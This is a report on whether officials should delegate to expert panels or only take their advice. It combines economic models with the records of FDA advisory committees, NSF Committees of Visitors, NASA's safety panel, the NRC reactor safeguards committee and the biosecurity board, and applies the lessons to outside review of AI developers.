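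Theory is divided on whether a decision-maker who delegates to an expert should keep a veto. Dessein found that keeping one usually leaves the decision-maker worse off than full delegation unless the conflict between their interests is extreme. Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication*, found that a veto is better at any level of disagreement if it makes the expert drop bad proposals that it would otherwise have carried out, and if such proposals are likely enough. Marino's condition seems to fit the release of AI models better. A government power to block releases could be useful even if officials never used it, because a developer might hold back a model that it expected them to block.

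All these results assume that the expert knows the answer, which is a strong assumption when there is no settled science of frontier assessment. Ottaviani relaxed it by letting the expert's information be right with probability t and otherwise pure noise, without the expert knowing which. The expected loss from delegation is then b² + (1 − t²)/12. Delegation still beats advice whenever advice is informative, but it beats deciding alone only if b is less than about 0.289t. If the panel's tests are right half the time, the minister should ignore the panel at half the level of bias that would justify ignoring one whose tests are always right.

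The minister may also know something that the panel does not, such as how a rule would affect allies or hospitals. *Accept or reject* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2014) studies a yes-or-no decision about a project of uncertain quality, which is closer to a release decision than a choice on a sliding scale is. It finds that advice and delegation lead to the same outcome when the decision-maker is uninformed and the bias is small. When the decision-maker has private information as well, advice is better than delegation, and better than a vote in which both sides must agree. This is the best theoretical case for keeping experts advisory, but it depends on the official having relevant knowledge, not merely disliking the experts' conclusion.

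Advice also does better when nobody knows which way the expert leans. If a panel is equally likely to be too strict or too lax by the same amount, Ottaviani showed that advice can do as well as the best limited delegation, and so beat full delegation. The minister doesn't know which way to correct the panel's reports and mostly takes them at face value, so the panel has no need to be vague. A new AI body whose members have no record yet might be in this position for a while.

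### More than one adviser

A minister can also consult a second expert. In *A model of expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001), a decision-maker hears two experts in turn. Consulting the second never helps if both lean the same way, but always helps if they lean in opposite directions. If opposed experts can also rebut each other, the decision-maker may learn the whole truth. This gives some theoretical support to the seats that the childhood vaccine commission reserves for a lawyer for injured people and a lawyer for manufacturers. It also suggests that a panel of ten AI specialists who all lean towards developers may add little to the advice of one, though a real panel would add more than the model implies, because its members usually know different things, whereas the model's two experts know the same facts.

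Dessein's result can reverse when advisers have opposing biases. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* considers a minister who hears from a junior official only through a senior one with the opposite bias. For some levels of disagreement, the minister does better by relying on this filtered advice than by delegating.

Battaglini's *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (2002) shows that when a decision has several dimensions, as most decisions about AI do, a decision-maker with two experts can generally learn everything they know, however large their conflicts of interest. The decision-maker does this by relying on each expert only for the part of the question on which that expert has no reason to mislead. For example, an adviser who wants quick releases may still be candid about which of two tests is more reliable.

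### Evidence, publicity and reputation

In Crawford and Sobel's model, nobody can check what the expert says. Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, contrasts this with an older approach in which experts can withhold information but cannot lie, because others can verify whatever they show. In that case, a developer with excellent test results will publish them, so outsiders can infer that a developer that publishes nothing has worse results. The developer with the next-best results then publishes too, to avoid being taken for the worst, and so on down the line. This reasoning holds only if outsiders know that the results exist, which is a further reason to let advisers demand records.

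In Ottaviani's version, published advice reaches an audience in which a share p corrects for the expert's bias b and the rest take the report literally. The expert then overstates x by b/(1 − p). If b is 0.1 and half the audience is credulous, every report is 0.2 too high. A minister who knows this subtracts 0.2 and learns x exactly, while credulous readers act on the inflated number. The expert stops at 0.2 because a higher report would push those readers too far even by the expert's own standard. The result is fragile because the minister has to know both b and p, but it shows how the same report could inform officials and mislead the public. Publication also makes advice harder to reject, especially if the government must answer it. That brings advice closer to delegation, which the minister should welcome in this model.

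Concern for reputation does not always keep advisers truthful. Ottaviani assumed that an adviser with only a professional reputation to protect would be truthful, but pointed to research in which such advisers still distort what they say. An adviser who wants to look competent has a reason to repeat the expected view, because an unusual opinion that turns out wrong is embarrassing.

People also don't behave quite as the theory predicts. *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) describes a laboratory experiment in which 466 people played managers and workers. The manager wanted the best of three projects, but only the worker knew which one was best. Both preferred the same project in three of the four possible situations, and their interests clashed in the fourth. Managers could take advice or delegate, and could also limit which projects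 the worker could choose.

In the experiment, managers kept the decision in 63% of cases when the chance of a clash of interests was 25%, and in 71% when it was 60%, a difference too small to establish a trend. Those who delegated set tighter limits as clashes became more likely, cutting the average number of permitted projects from 2.7 to 1.6. Workers were nearly always honest when interests matched, but when interests clashed they admitted it in at most 12% of cases. Even so, their advice was more informative than the simplest predictions implied. Managers earned significantly more from advice than from delegation at the middle level of conflict, and there was no significant difference at the other two. Where a clash was most likely, managers did worse under both arrangements than if they had ignored the worker and always picked the same project. The experiment suggests that the choice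 between advice and delegation is closer in practice than in the formulas, though its managers risked only a few euros and knew exactly how often interests would clash.

### How the law limits expert agencies

Legislatures often delegate decisions to experts, and administrative law consists largely of limits on those they delegate to. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) describes the problem much as economists do. An agency knows more than the legislature that created it and the courts that review it, but its aims may drift from its public purpose because of capture or internal pressures. If Congress and the courts intervene too much, they lose its expertise, and if they leave it alone, it may pursue its own goals.

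Some legal limits work like the ceiling in the model, such as the requirement that Congress give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide its choices and the clear-authority rule of *West Virginia v. EPA*. Other limits concern how the agency decides. It must give its true reasons, not a justification invented later, and consider the whole record of evidence. It may also learn from public comments on a draft rule. Courts can check whether the agency has met these requirements even if they cannot judge whether its final decision was correct. Caputo argues that procedure can partly make up for an overseer's lack of expertise.

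Congress would have a harder task than the minister in the model, who knows the expert's bias, b, and can calculate the right ceiling. It would have to write the limits for an AI agency before anyone knew which way the agency would lean.

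## Do regulators follow outside advice? The record of US drug approval

In difficult cases, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often consults a committee of outsiders before it decides whether to approve a drug. The committee votes in public, so researchers can compare its advice with the agency's decision in hundreds of cases, a kind of record that AI oversight does not yet have.

### How a committee works

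The FDA has about 30 advisory committees, many of them devoted to a branch of medicine such as cancer or heart disease. Two of them review opioid painkillers, and each has 11 core voting members under its charter, according to the Government Accountability Office's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026). Most committee members are doctors or scientists, and standing members serve for up to four years. The agency can also appoint temporary members for a single meeting. Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that temporary members made up half of the voters at 88 drug meetings, in *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*.

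The committees also include non-specialists. The law requires a consumer representative, and since 1991 the FDA has appointed a patient representative to speak for people affected by the condition under discussion. A committee may have a non-voting member from the drug industry. In April 2025 Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, announced that the agency would remove industry members wherever the law allowed.

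The FDA decides whether to call an advisory committee meeting, and for most drugs it doesn't. KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs* explains that the agency mainly consults committees about important new types of medicine and especially difficult decisions. Before a meeting, officials check the members' finances for conflicts of interest. At the meeting, the company and the agency's scientists present their analyses, and members of the public may speak. HealthDay's *Most speakers at FDA advisory committee meetings support drug approval* (2025) describes a study of 1,481 public testimonies from 2015 to 2023, most of which favoured approval.

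The FDA also writes the question on which the committee votes. In April 2026 it asked its cancer committee whether the company's trial of camizestrant, a breast cancer drug, had shown a clinically meaningful benefit. Patients in the trial switched to the drug as soon as a test found a certain mutation, without waiting for scans to show that the cancer had grown. The committee voted 6–3 that switching this way had not produced such a benefit. McKenzie's *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial* quotes Harpreet Singh, a former FDA official who attended without a vote. Singh thought members had become fixated on the lack of proof that patients lived longer, though the trial was too small to provide it, and would have preferred a broader discussion of how to test such a strategy.

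A yes-or-no vote can hide this sort of doubt, though perhaps less often than critics suppose. Greenberg, Hopen and colleagues (2025), in *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members*, read the transcripts of the cancer committee's votes from 2008 to 2022. Members explained 990 of their 1,021 votes and described the choice as difficult in only 92 of those explanations. They were more likely to find it difficult when the FDA asked whether a drug's benefits outweighed its risks than when it asked directly whether to approve the drug. One member complained of wanting a drug approved but having to answer the question about benefits and risks instead. Patient and consumer representatives didn't find voting significantly harder or easier than the scientists did.

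After the vote, the FDA can still approve a drug that every member opposed, or reject one that every member supported.

### How often the FDA agrees

Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, examined 376 voting meetings held from 2008 to 2015 on drugs and other medical products. The FDA's action differed from the committee's recommendation in 22% of the meetings. In three-quarters of these disagreements, the agency was stricter than its advisers.

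*When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019) reports 62 cases in which the FDA was stricter than its advisory committee. In 48 of them, the committee had supported a new product, and the FDA later approved 29 of those products. The FDA was more lenient in 21 cases, but 12 of these concerned safety measures, such as a new warning, that the committee wanted and the agency had not adopted a year later. So when they disagreed, the FDA tended to be slower than its advisers both to approve new drugs and to act against drugs already on sale.

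*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covered all 409 meetings of the FDA's human drug committees from 2010 to 2021. The FDA's actions by November 2022 matched 262 of the 298 votes that could be compared, or 88%. For votes on the first approval of a new drug, the rate of agreement depended on how long after the vote the comparison was made.

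| Committee's vote on a new drug | FDA action matched after one year | FDA action matched by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

The later totals are smaller because they leave out eight votes that a second vote on the same drug replaced.

Genevieve Kanter, a public policy scholar at the University of Southern California, read the right-hand column as a sign that the FDA was looking for reasons to approve drugs. *FDA follows most adcomm recommendations, study says* (Craven, 2023) quotes a commentary in which she suggested that the agency was really asking its committees, "What is preventing this drug from being approved right now?" She may be right, but the one-year column doesn't show a leaning toward approval. At that point the FDA and its committees disagreed about 30 drugs, and in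 22 of those cases the FDA had not yet approved a drug that the committee supported, much as Zhang and colleagues had found.

Among drugs that the FDA eventually approved, the median wait was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one. A company can use that time to collect better evidence, so many of the 20 approvals that followed an unfavourable vote were probably not cases of the FDA overruling its advisers. But the agency held a second vote on only eight drugs, six of which the committee had first opposed, and approved all eight afterwards. For most of the other drugs approved after an unfavourable vote, the advisers who had objected never got to judge whether the new evidence answered their objection.

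### Why agreement does not prove influence

Daval and colleagues offer three explanations for the high rate of agreement. The committee may persuade the FDA, it may predict what the FDA would have done anyway, or the FDA may arrange the meeting to get the answer it wants. An agreement rate of 88% is compatible with all three.

The second explanation is plausible because the advisers and the agency's scientists study the same trials, so if a drug plainly works, both will say so. Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA disagreed with its committees less often when the committee was closer to unanimous. This might mean that the FDA hesitates to defy a united committee, but it might equally mean that strong evidence convinces both the advisers and the agency.

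*Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (Forrest, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 studies and found only one, by Lavertu and Weimer in 2011, that tried to estimate the effect of the votes themselves. Lavertu and Weimer adjusted for other features of each case, including why the FDA had consulted a committee, and found that a larger share of favourable votes made approval more likely and quicker. This is the best evidence of influence, but it is observational. A good drug wins more votes and also impresses the agency, and statistical adjustment can only partly separate the effect of the votes from that of the drug's quality.

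The FDA's choice of cases also makes the figures harder to interpret. It tends to send committees difficult cases, where more disagreement would be expected, so 88% agreement may be more impressive than it looks. But the agency can avoid asking a committee that might give an unwelcome answer. Its vaccine advisers declined to endorse a third dose of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine for the general population, and a few months later the FDA authorised that dose without consulting them again.

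The agreement rate also excludes drugs that no committee reviewed. *More Transparency Might Bolster Trust in FDA Advisory Committees* describes an earlier study by Daval, which found that committees had reviewed 114 of the 482 new drugs the FDA approved between 2010 and 2021. *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased* (Craven, 2022) reports that the share fell from 59% in 2011 to 6% in 2021. The rate at which the FDA agreed with its advisers stayed about the same.

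The advisers probably still have some influence. Reshma Ramachandran, a health researcher at Yale, told KFF Health News that the FDA often calls a committee to help settle a dispute among its staff, and in those cases the agency has no settled view for the advisers to predict. But the 88%, like the 82% acceptance rate for the NTSB's recommendations, doesn't measure how often advice changed a decision. A similar figure for an AI company's outside panel would mean even less if the company chose which models the panel reviewed and wrote the questions.

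### The approval of aducanumab

The clearest recent case of open disagreement is aducanumab, an Alzheimer's treatment that Biogen sold as Aduhelm. The committee doubted that it worked and worried about its safety, and 10 of the 11 members voted against approval, according to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021 Involved Advisory Committee*. The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021.

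The public vote could not keep aducanumab off the market, but it made the approval harder for the FDA to defend, because critics could more easily show that independent experts had seen the same evidence and reached the opposite conclusion. Three advisers resigned in protest, among them Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard professor of medicine. The approval also prompted a congressional inquiry, which found that the agency had cut short its usual review and collaborated inappropriately with Biogen.

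There was a precedent in 2016, when the FDA approved eteplirsen, a drug for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy, after a negative vote by its outside advisers and a strong campaign by patients. Forrest and colleagues note that the director of the FDA's drug centre also overruled the agency's own scientific reviewers, after raising the concern that a rejection might threaten the manufacturer's survival. A senior official could therefore overrule the outside advisers and the staff scientists even when they agreed.

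### Fewer meetings and hand-picked panels

In 2025 the FDA consulted its advisory committees less often and disagreed with them more often. The investment bank Jefferies counted seven meetings and three decisions against the committee's vote, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. The agency approved UroGen's Zusduri and GSK's Blenrep after negative votes, and rejected Seikagaku's SI-6603 after a positive one. Between 2020 and 2024 it disagreed 16% of the time. Seven cases are too few to prove that the FDA's attitude changed, because at the old rate three or more disagreements would happen about 9% of the time.

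The fall in the number of meetings is much clearer. Lawrence (2026), in *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings*, counted 14 meetings of all kinds in 2025, down from 38 the year before. In April 2025 the health department, which oversees the FDA, fired most of the staff who knew how to organise them. That September George Tidmarsh, who then ran the drug centre, said he wanted to stop holding votes on individual drugs. He called them redundant because the FDA had begun to publish its rejection letters. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, replied that a letter explains a decision the agency has already made, whereas a meeting lets outsiders comment before the agency decides.

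Tidmarsh wanted to reserve committees for general questions, such as how to measure whether a Duchenne drug works. This has some merit, because the answer would help every company developing such a drug, and Singh's view of the camizestrant meeting also supports the idea. But a committee that discusses only general questions never gives a verdict that the public can compare with the FDA's decision.

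Whether the FDA consults its committees has depended a good deal on who is in charge. The drug centre had five directors in 2025, and Lawrence reports that three supported the committees, Tidmarsh opposed them and the fifth was sceptical. Companies could not tell what to expect. The agency told Sydnexis, which was developing a treatment for short-sightedness, to prepare for a committee meeting in September 2025. The company had spent millions of dollars preparing by August, when the FDA said the meeting was no longer necessary. The FDA rejected the drug in October.

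Meanwhile Makary held a different kind of meeting, which the FDA calls an expert panel. In July 2025 one of these panels discussed the prominent safety warning on hormone treatments for the menopause, which Makary already wanted to remove. The panellists gave short individual talks, did not deliberate together and did not vote. That November the FDA asked manufacturers to remove the warning, and Makary said the change was "based on" the panel.

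*Experts argue recent FDA expert panels may violate FACA requirements* (Craven, 2026) reports Daval and Kesselheim's argument that such panels may breach the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA). In 1993 an appeals court held that the Act applies when an agency asks people for advice as a group, but not when it asks each of them for individual advice. The FDA's website says that individual panellists may offer recommendations, and Daval and Kesselheim suspect that officials chose this wording to stay outside the law. They think a court might well disregard the wording, because the panels give the agency the appearance of independent advice without the risk of an unwelcome answer.

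Kesselheim resigned over aducanumab, so he is not neutral, but Kanter, who had no part in the article, also thinks the panels are probably unlawful. Kanter doubts that a lawsuit would achieve much. Few groups have enough at stake to bring one, and a victory might only force the FDA to open the panels to the public and screen their members. The agency could still choose people who agreed with it.

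Political officials may now have more say over the ordinary committees as well. Three FDA officials told Lawrence that the White House must approve new members, which career staff used to do. If so, the FDA's political superiors can influence the advice before the committee meets.

Committee meetings on drug applications resumed on 30 April 2026, after a nine-month gap. That day saw the vote on camizestrant and a 7–1 vote in favour of a prostate cancer treatment. In July the gene therapy committee met to vote on treatments for Duchenne and melanoma, according to *This Week at FDA*, a news round-up from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. In September a panel on medical devices supported Galleri, a test meant to detect many cancers early, as BioWorld reported. The FDA has therefore kept votes on individual products, which Tidmarsh had wanted to end, but its policy could change again.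 Makary resigned in May, and in July the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, reversed some of Makary's other policies. Diamantas has since resigned too, effective 4 December, and *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026) reports that Sara Brenner will take over.

### Conflicts of interest

Officials who want fewer meetings also say that committee members have conflicts of interest. GAO examined how the FDA handled such conflicts at the 17 meetings the opioid committees held between June 2018 and May 2025. The FDA issued 496 invitations to members, and members stood aside because of a conflict 15 times. It granted one waiver, to a member who owned between $25,000 and $50,000 of stock in two competing firms, saying that it needed the member's expertise and that the holding was a small part of the member's investments. Seven times, it let members take part despite ties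 that might make them look biased.

GAO complained that outsiders cannot judge these decisions because the FDA does not publish how it decides whether a member has a financial conflict. GAO did not conclude that any of the decisions was wrong. The FDA withdrew its guidance on the subject in 2019, intending to update it, and has still not issued a replacement that a law required more than 13 years ago. GAO recommended that the FDA set a timetable for the guidance, publish its current method in the meantime, and explain how it screens guest speakers. The health department agreed to all three recommendations. The inquiry did not cover the expert panels, which FDA officials regard as outside FACA.

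The rules also barely cover an indirect conflict of interest that affects non-specialist members. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) covers 234 voting meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of the meetings, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that received money from drug companies that year. At 11%, the group's donors included the company whose drug the committee was reviewing, and the representatives often did not disclose their role in the group at the meeting.

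Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether these ties changed anyone's vote. A study of 82 cancer committee meetings, cited by Forrest and colleagues, found no significant link between members' financial conflicts and their votes. But it looked at members' own finances, and a patient representative with no financial interest in a drug may still work for a charity that depends on its manufacturer.

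## How do outside review panels work in science agencies, and where do they fail?

The FDA's committees judge products that companies want to sell, but other US science agencies ask outsiders to examine the agency's own work, such as how it awards grants or whether it flies astronauts safely. An AI company that invites outsiders to review its safety decisions is in much the same position as these agencies, because it chooses its reviewers and decides how to respond to them. The agencies' panels rarely vote on yes-or-no questions, so nobody can calculate an agreement rate for them as Daval and colleagues did for the FDA. The evidence on them comes from audits, accident reports and a few well-documented disputes.

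### Grant decisions at the National Science Foundation

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research across science and engineering, has used Committees of Visitors since the 1970s to check how its staff decide on grants. The visitors, who are experts from universities, industry and the public sector, read confidential files, including rejected proposals and reviewers' comments. NSF sets most of their questions, as in its *Core Questions and Report Template* for 2014, and publishes their report. The office under review must reply in writing.

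The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Audit of NSF's Committees of Visitors* (2003) covered 11 of the 18 committees that met in the 2001 fiscal year. The 18 committees had 5 to 25 members each and met for one to three days. Together they cost NSF about $471,000 in pay and travel and took more than 11,000 hours of staff time, or roughly $26,000 and 600 hours per committee.

The committees led to some useful changes at NSF. Auditors followed up 40 of the more than 170 recommendations, and managers said they had acted on 24 and judged the other 16 impractical or already in hand. After one committee asked for better records of applicants' past achievements, a section head designed a template that every programme officer in the division then used. Preparing for a visit also helped some managers. One noticed gaps in a programme's coverage while assembling material for the committee.

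Committees found it harder to change what NSF funded. When one recommended more high-risk projects, managers replied that this would take money from proposals with better scores. NSF had to say what it planned to do about each recommendation, but not whether it had carried out the plan. Few managers kept records, so the figure of 24 comes largely from their own accounts. Staff also moved on quickly, and five of the 11 division directors the auditors interviewed had not been in their jobs when the committees met. The auditors recommended that NSF record what it did about each recommendation and give the record to the next committee, and NSF agreed.

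NSF's *Committees of Visitors* still describes the reviews as a regular activity, now held about every four years. After the 2013 reviews, ARCUS, a consortium of Arctic researchers, explained that the advisory committees of NSF's directorates (its main departments) chose the visitors. But on 15 April 2025 NSF closed 12 advisory committees, including those for biology, engineering and geosciences. Unless NSF has found another way to choose visitors, the managers under review may now have more say over who examines them.

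### NASA's safety panel

Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel in 1968, after a fire during a ground test of Apollo 1 killed three astronauts. NASA's administrator appoints up to nine members, no more than four of whom may be NASA employees. Members question managers, staff and contractors, and hold public meetings every quarter. They report to both the administrator and Congress, as the panel's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) shows. The panel keeps a public list of open recommendations, which puts some pressure on NASA to answer, but NASA may reject any of them.

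The panel can make a problem public. In December 2019 Boeing flew its Starliner capsule without a crew, and a clock error kept the capsule from reaching the space station. At a public meeting in February 2020, the panel disclosed a second software error, which Boeing had found and corrected during the flight. If Boeing had not corrected it, the error could have made thrusters fire wrongly as the capsule separated from its service module. The panel called for a wider review of Boeing's software testing, and NASA and Boeing explained the error to reporters the next day.

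The panel had done less well with the space shuttle. On 28 January 1986 Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing its crew of seven. An O-ring, a rubber seal between sections of a booster rocket, had failed in the cold and let hot gas escape. In its report for 1984 the panel had urged NASA to stop presenting the shuttle as "operational" in the way an airliner is, since it was still in development. This was a sound criticism of NASA's attitude, but it gave nobody a reason to postpone a particular launch. The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by former Secretary of State William Rogers, concluded that the panel's efforts had not been specific or immediate enough to prevent the accident.

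The Rogers Commission was at least as critical of NASA's internal safety staff. The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued against flying in the cold, and their managers overruled them. Nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the conference call. NASA headquarters had 20 people responsible for safety. One spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. An outside panel that met a few times a year could hardly make up for such weak internal oversight.

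Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing another seven people, because foam from the fuel tank had damaged a wing during launch. This time a recent chair of the panel had given a much stronger warning. In April 2002 Richard Blomberg told a House subcommittee that he had never been so concerned about the shuttle's safety. He was worried about postponed upgrades and ageing equipment, not foam, and he said nobody would know for sure when the safety margin had become too small.

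The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers had come to accept foam strikes as routine, much as they had accepted damaged O-rings before Challenger. It also found that NASA's safety staff still relied on funding from the programmes they were supposed to check. It recommended a separate technical authority with no responsibility for schedules or costs. In September 2003, every member of NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel resigned after criticism that the panel had been ineffective.

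Before both accidents, the panel or its former chairman correctly warned about the general conditions, but nobody on the panel identified the part that failed, which is not surprising in so complicated a machine. But NASA could agree with a general warning and still fly on schedule, whereas a warning about cold O-rings would have forced somebody to decide whether to launch.

### What Feynman added to the Challenger inquiry

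Richard Feynman, a Nobel Prize-winning theoretical physicist with no career in spaceflight, sat on the Rogers Commission. At a televised hearing he squeezed a piece of O-ring in a clamp, put it in iced water and then released it. The rubber was slow to spring back, so it could not have sealed a joint that opened within a fraction of a second.

Donald Kutyna, an Air Force general on the commission, had prompted Feynman to think about cold rubber. Kutyna later said that he had received NASA data on how the rings behaved at low temperatures from the astronaut Sally Ride, another member. So someone inside NASA already had the crucial fact, and Feynman could announce it without endangering a career there.

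Feynman's more original work was an appendix to the commission's report. NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. Feynman pointed out that the managers' figure meant NASA could launch a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, or about one in every 68 flights.

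Feynman also attacked the claim that the O-rings had a "safety factor" of three, which was based on an earlier flight where hot gas had eroded one ring only a third of the way through. The designers had not intended the rings to erode at all, so any erosion was a sign that something was wrong and could not show how much strength was left. Neither argument required much knowledge of rockets. Feynman reached them by asking engineers and managers the same question separately and comparing the answers, which an outsider could also do in an AI company.

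But Feynman had advantages that the safety panel lacked. He could work on the inquiry for months, the commission could call witnesses, and the accident had narrowed the question to one joint. He probably would not have picked out the O-rings beforehand from among the shuttle's many parts. The Thiokol engineers already understood the danger and needed someone with the power to stop the launch. Feynman's appendix also did not prevent NASA from growing used to foam strikes.

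The safety panel still exists, and its 2025 report, published in February 2026, warned of connected problems with the workforce, contracts, budgets and technical authority, according to NASA. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* adds that NASA's staff is heading for its smallest size since 1960, and that the panel thinks commercial contracts blur who is accountable for safety. Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, said such assessments would make the agency better, and the Republican chairman of the House science committee also praised the report. The warnings are broadly similar to those Blomberg gave in 2002, and praising them does not commit NASA to act on them.

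### The reactor safeguards committee

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards advises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can refuse to license a reactor. The commission appoints up to 15 members from several technical fields. They are independent of the NRC's staff and report directly to the commissioners, according to the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*. Most meetings are open, and members of the public may ask to speak. The committee reviews applications for new reactors, and its reports become part of the public record. If it recommends a new safety rule, NRC regulations have long called for a written answer within 90 days, with reasons for any refusal.

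In 1956 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards told the Atomic Energy Commission, the predecessor of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), that there was not enough information to be confident that an experimental reactor planned near Detroit would be safe. The commission issued a construction permit anyway and did not publish the advice. Members of Congress were angry when they learned of this, and in 1957 Congress wrote the committee into law and required it to report publicly on reactor applications.

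It was more successful in the mid-1960s, when companies were planning much larger reactors. Members worried that if the cooling failed, a molten core might break through the containment building. At their urging, the Atomic Energy Commission set up a task force on core melting in 1966, and regulators afterwards put much more emphasis on emergency cooling systems. The advice was influential partly because the Commission could refuse a licence, whereas NASA's panel advises the organisation that wants the flights to go ahead.

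An executive order of 23 May 2025 told the NRC to cut the committee's staff and functions to the legal minimum and to limit its reviews to "unique, novel and noteworthy" issues. Edwin Lyman, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, told Government Executive (2025) that the committee had recently added members to deal with new reactor designs and would now have to shed them. A narrower agenda might be sensible for a reactor that closely copies an approved one. But someone still has to decide which issues are novel, and the committee's reviews will be less useful if it can't dispute that decision.

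The committee continues to work. In January 2026 it elected Greg Halnon as chairman, announced a new member and confirmed its meeting schedule. In July a House member introduced the *Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act* (2026), which would change the committee's role in licensing. The regulator it advises has also become less independent. E&E News' *How the NRC lost its independence* reports that Energy Department officials now sit on the board carrying out the NRC's overhaul, which includes 18-month deadlines for reviewing reactor designs.

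### The biosecurity board and the bird flu papers

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity advises the government on biological research that people could misuse. Its charter, on the National Institutes of Health (NIH) page *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*, allows up to 25 voting members with backgrounds from virology to law enforcement and publishing. The board works at the government's request. An NIH employee calls its meetings and approves the agendas, and NIH funds much of the research in question. The charter does not require anyone to respond to the board's advice.

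In the autumn of 2011 the board considered two unpublished papers from NIH-funded research. Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 can be deadly to people but had rarely spread between them. In December the board recommended withholding key details because it feared that someone could use the methods to create and release a dangerous virus. It could not enforce the recommendation, but the journals *Science* and *Nature* held the papers back while the argument continued.

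The authors then revised their papers and supplied more data. On 29 March 2012, the day the board began a closed two-day meeting, the government issued a policy requiring federal agencies to review the risks of research on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), members voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further revision. CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* quotes them as saying that the additional information had changed the "risk-benefit calculation".

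Michael Osterholm, a board member who had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, thought that NIH had arranged the result. He wrote to Amy Patterson, the official through whom the board reported to the government, that the agenda and speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". He also called a security briefing "incomplete" and "useless", according to CityNews' *No attempt to steer biosecurity board's decision on bird flu studies* (2012). Patterson denied it. CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* reports her reply that she had sent members a draft agenda on 21 March and could find no comment on it from him. (Osterholm directs the centre at the University of Minnesota that publishes CIDRAP's news, though its reports covered both sides.)

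Nobody proved the charge, and Osterholm himself voted to publish Kawaoka's paper after the same briefings, which suggests the revised papers did change minds. But Patterson's defence is incomplete, because NIH had paid for the research, staffed the board and invited the experts, so it could have tilted the discussion without meaning to. Francis Collins, then NIH's director, accepted the board's advice in April, and both papers appeared within a few months.

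The board has had a clearer influence on how officials talk about such research. In 2014 the government stopped funding some experiments that might make flu and certain coronaviruses more dangerous, and asked the board what to do next. In 2016 the board proposed the term "gain-of-function research of concern" for the small group of experiments that deserved extra oversight. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) uses a version of the term and notes that Congress and the media often do too. In 2017 the White House science office recommended that departments review such projects before funding them.

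The board's latest assignment is to find ways to reduce the risk that AI models trained on biological data will help someone design a dangerous pathogen, including by testing what the models can do. But NIH lists only five voting members, so three would make a quorum, and it lists no meeting since November 2024. The posted charter dates from April 2024, so it was due for renewal in April 2026. The assignment also refers to a 2024 research policy, but the government replaced its earlier policies with a new one in July 2026, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*.

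### Questions, time and access

The H5N1 dispute was unusual because a member complained publicly, but an agency can shape a panel's conclusions without anyone noticing. In 2002 NSF asked a new committee to judge whether the whole foundation was meeting its goals. NSF staff gave it examples of successful research, called "nuggets", which they had chosen because they were outstanding. The committee also had the visitors' reports and access to programme files, but it relied heavily on the nuggets and concluded that NSF had met every goal. The committee itself questioned this way of choosing evidence. NSF replied that statistical sampling "is not designed to select outstanding examples", but the auditors' objection was that NSF had selected outstanding examples. An AI company could get a similarly favourable verdict by showing a panel its best safety results.

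A random sample is better, though it still leaves most decisions unseen. NSF's *OCE Committee of Visitors* describes a two-day review of marine research in June 2023. The visitors examined 106 of 4,291 decisions, about 2.5%, from a random selection drawn by NSF staff. This is probably enough to find a common fault in how staff handle proposals. It would be a poor way to find a single disastrous decision, and a panel on frontier AI would often be looking for something that rare.

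Legal authority doesn't guarantee a board access to information. The National Science Board, which governs NSF, must by law approve the agency's budget. Yet members told Scientific American (*Entire NSF science advisory board fired by Trump administration*) that the White House budget office had instructed NSF's leaders not to share spending details with them.

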